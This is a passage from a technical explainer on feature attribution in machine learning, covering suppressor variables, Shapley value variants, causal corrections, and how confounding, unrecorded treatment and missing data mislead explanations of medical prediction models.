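The first patient's breakfast was exactly average, but it still raises the score. People with a reading of 135 have usually eaten more than that, so diabetes is more likely in a patient who hasn't. For the second patient, breakfast has a much larger score than blood glucose. Anyone who took that score for a finding about the disease would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

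### Whether breakfast should get any credit

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature unrelated to the outcome should get no credit. They want attribution methods to have the "statistical association property", which means that a method gives non-zero scores only to features statistically associated with the outcome. Most popular methods, including the usual versions of SHAP, don't have it. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), argues that association should be a precondition for calling a feature important, because people commonly read scores as showing a relation to the outcome.

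Their argument depends on how people use the scores. A doctor who knows that breakfast doesn't cause or reveal diabetes might see its large score and reject the better of two models. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar problem with age and blood pressure. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust each patient's reading, and age gets a score. A researcher looking for new risk factors would then investigate age by mistake. An auditor checking for discrimination could also be misled, because a high score on a protected attribute such as gender may only mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another measurement.

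Haufe and colleagues even question whether a model like this "uses" the suppressor. If the first patient had eaten 40 grams more, the reading would have risen by 16, the formula would have subtracted 16, and the prediction would have stayed the same. The model's output is statistically independent of breakfast because r contains only the disease and the noise.

But if a clerk types 100 instead of 60 for breakfast and leaves the glucose reading unchanged, the predicted risk falls from 66% to 0.3%. Breakfast is therefore functionally relevant in the sense of Raskutti and colleagues. The two results are compatible because eating changes both inputs, while the typing error changes only the breakfast entry. A clinic needs the second result to know which entries its staff must get right, and a tool that gave breakfast a score of zero would hide it.

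This is the main argument for the opposing view, that an attribution should report whatever the model uses. The standard tests also support that view. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what several methods do in a two-feature problem much like this one. A common test of faithfulness removes a feature and checks whether the predictions get worse. Removing the suppressor makes them worse whenever its noise is correlated with the useful feature's noise, so an attribution method that gave suppressors no credit would look unfaithful.

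Permutation importance, which shuffles one column among the cases and measures the loss of accuracy, also assigns importance to the suppressor. In the glucose example, it overstates how much the breakfast column helps. Shuffling the breakfasts makes the formula subtract another patient's meal and rank 5.1% of the pairs wrongly, more than twice the error rate of a model without the breakfast column.

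Both sides are right about the model but disagree about what "importance" should measure. Association with the outcome is also a weaker condition than it may sound. A glucose reading is associated with diabetes, but it is as causally irrelevant as breakfast, because changing the reading neither causes nor cures the disease.

### A used feature and its unused copy

A related dispute is about how to fill in the features absent from a set when calculating Shapley values. The marginal version treats the features as independent, as the earlier linear formula did. The conditional version draws the absent values from cases that match the known features. In software, these versions often go by the names "interventional" and "observational", but the intervention changes only the software's inputs, not the world.

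The difference is easiest to see when one feature is a copy of another. Suppose a laboratory stores every glucose reading in two columns, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal and record the reading's difference from the average. The model's prediction is f = x₁, so it ignores the second column. One patient has a 2 in both columns.

In the marginal version, x₂ never changes the output, so it gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 2. In the conditional version, x₂ reveals x₁, so knowing either column alone gives an expected prediction of 2. The column added first moves the prediction from 0 to 2, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each column gets 1, so the unused copy gets half the credit. For normally distributed columns on the same scale with a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the patient's unused column would still get 0.9 out of the total of 2.

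Janzing and colleagues call the use of conditional expectations here "conceptually wrong" and defend the marginal version. By their reasoning, the copy should get no credit because changing the numbers in its column doesn't change the prediction. Chen and colleagues call the marginal version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. A hospital needs the marginal scores to decide which column it can safely stop filling in, and the conditional scores to look for a substitute column.

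The marginal version also has a drawback, because it feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a patient whose two glucose columns disagree. This is harmless for f = x₁, but training does little to constrain what a more flexible model outputs for impossible patients.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the marginal and conditional versions as "a source of controversy". The two are also easy to mix up. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines both correctly, but then says that the conditional version credits only the features relevant to the model's behaviour, when it is the marginal version that does this.

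Both the marginal and conditional versions give breakfast credit, so choosing between them doesn't solve the problem of crediting a feature unrelated to the outcome. On the log-odds scale, the marginal version gives breakfast −6.4 for the patient who ate 100 grams and 0 for the patient who ate an average breakfast. The conditional version gives it −2.1 and +1.1, respectively.

### Activation patterns

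In 2014 a group led by Stefan Haufe proposed a remedy for linear models. The group worked on brain imaging, where suppressors are common. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures from activity in one brain region and improves by subtracting noise recorded at an unaffected region.

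A linear model's weights show how to combine the features to recover the outcome. Haufe's group proposed reporting the reverse relation, which is how each feature varies with the model's output. They called the result an activation pattern. For a model with one output, a feature's score is its covariance with that output. In the glucose example, the covariance of breakfast with glucose is 250 and the variance of breakfast is 625, so breakfast scores

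0.4 × 250 − 0.16 × 625 = 0

and glucose scores 121.6. The useful part of the calculation is that it includes the relation between the features, which the weights alone leave out. Wilming and colleagues show that in their two-feature problem the suppressor's pattern is exactly zero however strongly the noise is correlated.

The remedy takes little computation and works after training, but a pattern measures how each feature covaries with the model's prediction, not whether the model uses that feature. An unused copy of the glucose column would also score 121.6. A pattern also doesn't correct for confounding. In the diligence example, the Portuguese score still covaries with the predicted maths score, so it still gets false credit. And because a pattern gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, it can't explain why one patient's predicted risk is 66% and another's is 0.3%.

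### Why one feature at a time is not enough

Covariance gives breakfast a score of zero because it is computed for each feature separately. The same approach works without linear models if each feature's score is the outcome predicted from that feature alone, minus the average outcome. Breakfast again scores zero. However, scoring features separately can miss those that matter only in combination.

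A staircase lamp has one switch at the top of the stairs and one at the bottom, and it is on when exactly one of them is up, a relation called exclusive-or. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The lamp is then on half the time whether the first switch is up or down, so that switch alone gives no information about the lamp. The same is true of the second switch, but the two together determine whether the lamp is on. Any method that considers one feature at a time gives both switches zero credit. Any method that strictly follows the association requirement must do the same, because neither switch on its own is associated with the lamp.

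No statistic that credits the switches and ignores breakfast can work in every case. Suppose someone encrypts a one-bit message with a random one-bit key, and transmits a 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The key is a suppressor, because it is independent of the message but a model needs it to decode the transmission, just as it needs breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

One dataset has columns for the first switch, the second switch and the lamp, and the other has columns for the key, the transmission and the message. Both contain the same four rows, each equally often, with a 1 in the third column whenever the first two differ. The first switch is a cause of the outcome, while the key is a suppressor. Because the records are identical, only knowledge of how they arose can distinguish the two cases.

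### Patterns for one case, and whitening

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, extends activation patterns to complicated models and single predictions. It has two steps:

1. Fit a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around the case of interest. Existing tools such as LIME and one version of SHAP already do this.
2. Take real training cases, giving more weight to those close to the case of interest, and measure how each feature varies with the formula's output.

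The second step uses the formula's output instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the model. The researchers first tried the method on a version of exclusive-or with a suppressor added. The label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. The model's inputs are the first signal plus noise, the second signal minus the same noise, and the noise by itself. LIME, SHAP and a method based on the model's gradient all gave the noise column a substantial score, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

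The published derivation gives breakfast a score of exactly zero, but it assumes that the covariances near the case match those in the whole population. They differ in a very small neighbourhood. Among patients with almost the same breakfast and reading, the two barely vary together, so the cancellation that gave breakfast a score of zero disappears and the scores return to the ordinary weights. A user therefore has to choose a neighbourhood small enough for the linear formula to describe the model, yet wide enough to contain the correlations that reveal the suppressor.

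A larger test used 40,000 artificial images, each with a shape made of four squares on a noisy background. In some images the researchers blurred the background, so that pixels beside the shape carried information about the noise on top of it. Those pixels are suppressors, and the correct explanation highlights only the shape. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could appear anywhere in any rotation on a blurred background, two simple edge detectors did as well or better without using the model. The shapes had sharp edges, and the edge detectors failed in the examples shown of simulated brain scans, where the lesions had softer edges.

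The researchers also tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers. This is fair for comparing methods, but someone explaining a real model doesn't have those answers. PatternLocal also needs plenty of training cases near the one being explained, and each feature must mean the same thing in all of them. Medical scans taken from a standard angle meet the second condition better than holiday photographs do.

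Suppression depends on correlated features, so another approach is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations that have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations of this kind with sixteen attribution methods, on small versions of the same sort of image. Three of the transformations raised the average quality of the explanations almost to the level reached without blurring, though the gains varied a lot between attribution methods.

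The ranking was nearly reversed in the two-feature problem. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the others can't predict linearly, removed the suppressor from the best model. On the images it was one of the two weakest transformations, and Clark and colleagues explain that its success with two features doesn't carry over to larger numbers of features. They conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection.

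In the glucose example, partial regression succeeds. It replaces the glucose reading with the reading minus 0.4 for every gram of breakfast, apart from a constant. This new column, r, contains all the useful information about diabetes, so the model can ignore the breakfast column, which gets zero credit. Breakfast still affects the predictions because it is used to calculate r. A careless reader would miss this and continue to call the new column "glucose".

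### Adding the causal graph

Martin and Haufe use the graph directly. They call the features already in the set the context. Ordinary Shapley values observe the context, and their version, cc-Shapley, sets it by intervention instead. For a feature X and a context S, the contribution is

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. To score breakfast, imagine setting the glucose reading to 135 by hand. The reading then no longer depends on breakfast or on diabetes, so knowing the breakfast reveals nothing about the disease, and breakfast gets exactly zero.

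Scoring glucose involves imagining that we set the breakfast. Nothing else influences what people eat in this example, so setting the breakfast gives the same result as observing it, and glucose keeps its scores of +36.5 and +3.6 for the two patients. The benefit of knowing the breakfast now counts towards glucose alone. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the outcome in the graph scores zero in every context.

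The method also distinguishes the lamp example from the message example. When the lamp is on, each switch gets a quarter. When the message is 1, the transmission gets a quarter and the key gets nothing. Crediting the switches is desirable here, but strictly it breaks the association requirement, since neither switch is associated with the lamp on its own. Martin and Haufe's guarantee covers only cases where every open path in the graph produces an association, and exclusive-or is the standard exception.

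A second simulation, which replaces breakfast with body mass index (BMI), shows a worse error. BMI does raise the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. It also directly raises blood glucose and long-term blood sugar, and the model receives both measurements. At a given glucose level, a high BMI explains part of the reading, as a big breakfast did, so ordinary Shapley values for high BMI are negative. cc-Shapley makes them positive. The association requirement would not have caught this error, because it only rules out scores for unrelated features and doesn't check the sign of the others.

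Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and looked at how adding a second feature changed the coefficient of the first. Where the second feature was mostly a collider, observing it often moved the coefficient far from its original value, but intervening on it left the coefficient nearly unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the systems were linear and their noise was not normally distributed. Real data may not meet these conditions.

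The only real-world example concerns eight proteins, with a causal graph taken from earlier biological work. For two of them, ordinary Shapley values differed from the proteins' simple association with the target protein, and cc-Shapley values differed less. This is weak evidence that the cc-Shapley values are better, because nobody knows the correct scores and the researchers computed both sets on data simulated from the assumed graph. They used the real measurements only to fit the simulation.

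Martin and Haufe find that most earlier causal versions of Shapley values fail on the breakfast example. Two give zero to glucose as well as breakfast, because neither causes diabetes. A third measures effects on the model's output, which both inputs affect, and gives high-carbohydrate breakfasts a negative score again. A fourth adds features only in causal order, so breakfast is always added before glucose and correctly gets zero. But this method treats mediators inconsistently, because X gets credit if it affects Y through M but not if Y affects X through M, although X and Y are associated in both cases.

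cc-Shapley has its own drawbacks. Its scores don't add up to the prediction. For the patient who ate 100 grams, they total +3.6 points, although the predicted risk is 14.7 points below average. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With eight features, each one has 128 possible contexts, and each context needs two fitted models. The scores describe the outcome and its best possible predictor, so a clinic can't use them to learn how its own software treats the breakfast entry.

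Above all, cc-Shapley needs the right causal graph with no hidden confounders, which the subscription company didn't have. Even with the right graph, its scores are not causal effects, because the feature under study is still only observed. In the diligence example, the student with a Portuguese score of 2 got a false attribution of 2 when nobody had recorded diligence. With diligence recorded and the graph known, cc-Shapley still gives the Portuguese score an attribution of 1, half the original error, because one of its two contexts is the empty set, in which students with good Portuguese are still mostly the diligent ones.

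## Hospital records: unrecorded treatment and selective testing

The subscription customers and the breakfast patients were simulated, but the same kinds of error occur with real patients. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than those without.

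*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains where the rule came from. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule therefore matched the records, but a hospital that followed it would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

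The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't look inside the networks to find others like it. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, although it was somewhat less accurate. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is how often a model gives the higher risk to the patient who died when every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

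### A model that people can read

Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets with a newer kind of model. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each one with 46 features, such as age, heart rate and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model is a generalised additive model, which has the form

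log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

where each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. Anyone can plot a curve and see how much each value of a feature adds to the predicted risk.

Each curve averages zero over the training patients. If the model has no pair terms, the height of a curve at a patient's value is therefore also that feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale, by the same reasoning as for a linear model. The explanation is always faithful to the model because it consists of the same terms the model adds up to make a prediction.

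The model with pairs was readable and no less accurate than the alternatives. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Two more of its terms looked suspicious, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Nobody had noticed either pattern in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they present this as something to investigate.

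### Treatment as a mediator

Good care can make a condition that raises risk appear to lower it. Suppose doctors send 90% of asthma patients to intensive care, but only 20% of other patients.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share given intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Death rate with intensive care | 6% | 4% |
| Death rate without it | 25% | 15% |

Asthma patients die more often at both levels of care, but their overall death rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.9%, compared with 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.8% for the others. If one patient in ten has asthma, the average risk is 12.3%. A model whose only feature is asthma gives an asthma patient a predicted risk of 7.9% and an attribution of −4.4 points.

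It is tempting to call intensive care a hidden confounder, but a confounder has to affect the feature, and intensive care doesn't give anyone asthma. The graph has two paths:

asthma → intensive care → death

asthma → death

Intensive care mediates the effect of asthma on the risk of death, so the model's estimate of the total effect is correct, unlike in the examples about discounts and diligence. If a person without asthma acquired it, and doctors responded as they usually do, that person's risk of dying from pneumonia would fall by 4.9 points.

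The hospital wants the prediction in order to decide who gets care, so it needs to know each patient's risk of death without intensive care. That risk is 25% for asthma patients and 15% for the others. The prediction misleads the reader because the label records deaths under the care that patients actually received. If the hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would start with the asthma patients, and their death rate would rise from 7.9% to at least 25%.

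Recording the treatment would help, because a model with a column for intensive care could predict each patient's risk with that column set to "no". Asthma would then raise the predicted risk. This gives the right answers in the invented example because I gave doctors no reason other than asthma to choose one patient over another. Real doctors also send people to intensive care because they look very ill. How ill a patient looks then affects both care and death, so it is a true confounder of the effect of care. Hospitals may record it badly or not at all.

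### Correcting the score by hand

Caruana and colleagues propose having an expert edit the model, either by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This is easy with an additive model because changing one term doesn't change the others.

The hard part of redrawing the asthma term is knowing what value to give it. In the invented example, the model's log-odds of death are 0.54 lower for asthma patients than for the others, but without intensive care they should be 0.64 higher. Deleting the term sets the difference to zero, which makes less than half of the needed correction. An expert who knows only that asthma is dangerous can get the sign right, but must get the size from a source other than these records.

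Removing the asthma column and retraining is not a safe alternative, because a retrained model could learn part of the same pattern from the pneumonia data's columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the curves of the features correlated with it.

The usual accuracy test can't show whether an edit to a model was a good idea. The asthma patients in the test set received intensive care, just like those in the training set, so a model that correctly predicts they would be at high risk without that care would score worse. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) says that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, is not safe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it first.

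### What a missing test tells the model

Most patients in the pneumonia data had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Whoever prepared the data entered 0 when nobody had measured it or when staff assumed it was normal. The model learned to predict a lower risk of death when the value was 0. Caruana and colleagues think doctors rarely ordered the test for patients who seemed healthy.

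Some datasets record this information in a flag, a separate column that is 1 when the test is missing and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients are seriously ill, and that 30% of these die, compared with 2% of the rest. Doctors order a certain blood test for 80% of the seriously ill and 10% of the others, and the test has no effect on patients. Then 20.7% of the tested patients die, but only 3.5% of the untested ones. The overall death rate is 7.6%, so a model whose only input is the flag gives "test missing" an attribution of −4.1 percentage points.

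This time the problem is confounding, since illness causes both the test and the deaths. The test flag reflects a doctor's judgment of the patient's condition. Its link with deaths doesn't mean that cancelling blood tests would save lives. The model's predictions can also become wrong if the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival. A patient who isn't seriously ill will then have a test on file, and the model will put that patient's risk at 20.7%, about ten times the true figure.

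In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined whether a doctor's decision to order a laboratory test was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For 233 of the 272 types of test they studied (86%), patients who had the test ordered differed in three-year survival from those who did not, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Usually the patients with an order had a higher death rate. They had a lower one for 22 tests, including cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

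The time of the order was even more informative. A white blood cell count outside the normal range can indicate an infection or leukaemia, among other things, and patients with a normal count did better overall. But only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient.

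Repeated tests showed the same pattern. When a normal count came less than a day after an earlier test, 78.9% of patients survived. When the tests were at least a year apart, survival was higher even for patients with abnormal counts, at 97.4% for low counts and 95.3% for high ones.

Agniel and colleagues then compared two sets of models, one using the results of a test and the other using its timing. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped (68%). These patients had two tests of the same type, so timing included the interval between them, which was often the most useful single predictor. With one test per patient, timing and results did about equally well. The best single predictor was the hour or day of the order for 118 types of test, and the result or its high/low flag for 126.

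Some of the timing effect could be biological, because certain measurements rise and fall over the day. But researchers can also easily mistake an effect of sampling for a biological one. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily cycle in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the cycle came at least partly from staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

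Agniel and colleagues object to treating these patterns as noise, since they reflect a doctor's judgement that may appear nowhere else in the file. That is a good reason to keep them when making forecasts in the same hospital. But other hospitals have different routines, and a score for "4 am" may be of little use in predicting outcomes there. Agniel and colleagues also point out that no doctor would delay a test to improve a patient's chances.

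### Three kinds of missing data

The meaning of a gap depends on why it is there. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases, which Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, apply to medical records:

- *Missing completely at random.* Every patient has the same chance of a gap, for instance because a laboratory drops one tube in fifty.
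- *Missing at random.* The chance of a gap depends only on recorded facts. A clinic might test everyone over 65 and a random tenth of younger patients, and have everyone's age on file.
- *Missing not at random.* The chance of a gap also depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. A nurse might write down a patient's pulse only if it seems abnormal.

A "test missing" flag means something different in each case, but it never measures the effect of taking the test. If the laboratory drops tubes at random, the flag carries no information, and any score it gets is due to chance in training. In the clinic, the flag carries information about age, so a model that already has age doesn't need the flag but may still use it, as the subscription model used ad spend in place of usage and upgrades. In the nurse's case, the flag may be the only record of her judgement.

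Analysts often drop every patient with missing data. When the data are missing because of accidents such as dropped tubes, this only makes the dataset smaller, but in hospital records it usually changes the mix of patients too. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic. Anaesthetists grade patients by their general health, and those in class 4, who have a life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Keeping only patients with plenty of data therefore favours sicker patients.

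The gaps can also depend on treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that researchers may identify from hospital billing codes. Patients can receive one of two fluids, albumin or a cheaper salt solution. Because albumin costs more, its recipients are more likely to have a sepsis code, while patients given the salt solution get one only if they are very ill. Among patients with the code, those on albumin therefore look healthier, and a naive comparison overstates its benefit. The billing code is a collider because it depends on both treatment and severity of illness, just as the scholarship depended on both maths and Portuguese.

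Analysts can test whether data are missing completely at random, but the other two cases are very hard to tell apart because the difference depends on unrecorded facts, as the assumption behind double machine learning did. A nurse could tell analysts which case applies by explaining when she writes a pulse down.

### How imputation moves the credit

Analysts can impute the missing values instead of dropping patients. Filling in the average gave the student who missed her Portuguese exam an attribution of zero. With more than one feature, filling in the average can also attribute the prediction to the wrong feature.

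Take two blood measurements, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The outcome equals A, and B has no effect. With complete data, a linear model learns a coefficient of 1 for A and 0 for B. Now delete half of the A values completely at random, and fill the gaps with the average, 0. This halves the variance of A and its covariance with both B and the outcome. If a and b are the new coefficients, least squares requires

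0.5a + 0.4b = 0.5

0.4a + b = 0.8

which gives a = 0.53 and b = 0.59. B now has the larger coefficient, although it does nothing. For half the patients it is the only clue to A, and a linear model has to use the same coefficients for everyone. So even the most harmless kind of gap can produce a false attribution.

A better method estimates each missing A from B, here as 0.8 × B. The coefficients then return to exactly 1 and 0. But if a patient has B = 2 and no recorded A, the software fills in 1.6 for A, and the model gives A an attribution of 1.6 and B an attribution of 0. A doctor would see a high attribution for a test the patient never had, even though the software calculated the test's value entirely from B.

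Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, tested several ways of handling missing values on real data. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values completely at random, filled the gaps, trained models, and compared the Shapley values with those from the complete data. They also let XGBoost, the program behind the subscription model, work with the gaps directly. The table gives some of the errors for a dataset of California house prices with 20% of the values missing.

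| Treatment of gaps | Prediction error | Shapley value error |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with the average | 0.254 | 0.175 |
| missForest (predict each gap with decision trees) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| DIMV (predict each gap as if the data were normally distributed) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| Leave gaps, use XGBoost | 0.223 | 0.354 |

The method with the best predictions did not have the most accurate Shapley values. An analyst who chose by prediction error alone would pick XGBoost with gaps over DIMV and get Shapley values with more than six times the error.

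That comparison is unfair to XGBoost. The reference Shapley values for house prices came from a linear regression, and a different kind of model would give different values even with no missing data. XGBoost's error hardly changed as the missing share rose from 20% to 80% (0.354 and 0.346), which suggests that most of the error came from the change of model. The evidence against leaving gaps unfilled is stronger for images of handwritten digits, where the models were of the same kind. XGBoost's Shapley error on those images rose from 0.038 to 0.142 and was the highest at every level of missing data.

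In the XGBoost model, missing entries also had large Shapley values. With 40% of the house-price data missing, a missing district income sometimes had a score of about +1.6. The researchers had deleted the data at random, so the gaps had no connection to house prices. In a hospital dataset, a reader could easily mistake such a score for evidence of a doctor's judgement.

Vo and colleagues measure a feature's overall importance by the average size of its Shapley values. They show that, in a linear model with one feature, importance tends to fall as more patients have missing values, because filling in the average gives those patients a score of zero. They add that missing values in the training data can raise importance by making the slope steeper. This effect on the slope should be very small in a large dataset with values missing at random, because the feature's variance and its covariance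 with the outcome shrink by the same proportion.

All their gaps were completely random, so the experiments say little about hospitals where doctors choose whom to test.

### Uncertainty about the missing values

An imputed value looks like any other number in the file. In the example with A and B, the best estimate of A for the patient with B = 2 was 1.6, but the true values of A for such patients have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the analyst fills in 1.6 and then treats it as a measured value, the model's attributions will look more certain than they are.

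Multiple imputation deals with this by filling each gap several times with different plausible values. The analyst then trains a model on each completed dataset and combines the results. The combined uncertainty includes the variation both within and between the datasets.

In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) tested whether confidence intervals for explanations are reliable when missing values have been filled in. They simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values under each of Rubin's three mechanisms, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. For three kinds of explanation, including the average size of the Shapley values, they calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the right answer 95% of the time.

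Filling each gap only once usually gave confidence intervals that missed the true value too often. Filling gaps with averages did especially badly for Shapley values and permutation importance, partly because it also shifted the estimates. Multiple imputation gave coverage close to 95% in most cases, and its intervals were generally wider, as they should be. Coverage could still fall when values were not missing at random, which matters most for selective testing.

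Golchian and Wright also deleted 40% of the values from a dataset of 1,599 red wines and predicted the wines' quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with averages filling the gaps. Using averages also drastically reduced the importance of alcohol, the most important feature. The ranking of the features stayed roughly the same, so the ranking alone would have shown little of this change.

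In these experiments, the standard for a correct explanation is the average explanation that models trained on complete data would give. A perfect interval of this kind for the pneumonia data would still contain a negative score for asthma, because filling in patients' missing test results doesn't add the unrecorded treatment to the data.

### Readable models as fault detectors

When people can read a whole model, they can trace its oddities to faults in the data. Caruana's group has used additive models this way for years and now calls its version the explainable boosting machine. Each feature's curve is the sum of many small decision trees, so it can show sudden jumps that a smoother curve would hide.

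Heart rate in the pneumonia data is the best example. Chen and colleagues found that the model's risk curve was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, as expected, but it was also high and perfectly flat between 38 and 125 beats per minute, a range that includes every normal pulse. The model added 0.22 to the log-odds of death across that range. The curve was lowest, at −0.04, for a heart rate of 0.

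No patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. The value was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered their heart rate normal and not recorded it. With no data in the normal range, the model had interpolated between the dangerous values on either side. If the hospital later began recording every heart rate, the model would give a patient with a healthy rate of 80 about 30% higher odds of death than the same patient with no rate recorded.

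Chen and colleagues say that previous users of the data had not noticed the gap. They expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same mistake, but in a way that users would not see. A plot of Shapley values for the patients in the file might not reveal the mistake either, because it would have no points between 38 and 125 to show what the model predicts there.

Ordinary imputation wouldn't help much because the recorded heart rates include no normal ones to learn from. The researchers instead lowered the flat part of the curve to match the risk at 0. This is a reasonable guess, but it gives a pulse of 45 and a pulse of 120 the same risk because the data provide no way to distinguish them. In intensive-care records, a sophisticated imputation method still left spikes in the curve for urea. Patients with an imputed value had a different risk from patients whose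 tests showed the same value.

The curves can also help to show whether gaps in the data are completely random. Chen and colleagues give missing values a code outside the normal range, such as −5, and check whether the curve at that code differs from zero. If gaps are equally likely for everyone, patients with a gap should have average risk. In a trial of the method with 30% of ages missing, the test gave a false alarm in 0.5% of the datasets with random gaps and detected the problem in 89% of those where the gaps depended on other features. An older test by the statistician Roderick Little had rates of 5.5% and 100%. A test at the 5% level is supposed to give about 5% false alarms. The researchers count their lower rate as an advantage, but their test missed one real problem in nine. Because it uses only the outcome, it could also miss gaps that depend on something unrelated to the patient's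 risk.

All of this depends on a reader noticing that something is wrong. Doctors objected to the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but the false benefit of advertising in the subscription example would have raised no such objection. A real discovery can also look as odd as a fault, so an expert who edits every surprising curve may remove a real effect.

In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and a change in health insurance. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact of the model. Readers can't tell from the curve alone which of these explanations is right.

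Different readable models can also show different patterns in the same data. Chang, Tan and colleagues compared several kinds of additive model in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). They found that those using only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups of patients unfairly, and they judged the tree-based kind the most trustworthy overall. But a model that keeps more features takes longer to check. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, and their paper examines only the six largest for each of three patients.

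## X-rays: hospital and equipment stand in for disease

Doctors could object to the asthma rule because the pneumonia records had a column for asthma, but an X-ray has no such columns. The computer receives a grid of pixel brightness values, and no single pixel corresponds to a fact about the patient. The usual model for images is a convolutional neural network, which detects small patterns such as edges and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. A common version, DenseNet-121, has about seven million adjustable numbers, so nobody can check it curve by curve.

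A network like this can easily learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being what the model is meant to detect. Radiology staff put a metal letter in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter varies between hospitals, as do the scanners and image-processing software. These differences can serve as shortcuts because some hospitals have a larger share of sick patients than others.

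### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

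This gap is partly due to differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff take to inpatients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Differences in labeling also contributed to the gap. The program that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used.

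When researchers pool such data, the hospital becomes a confounder:

look of the X-ray ← hospital → pneumonia label

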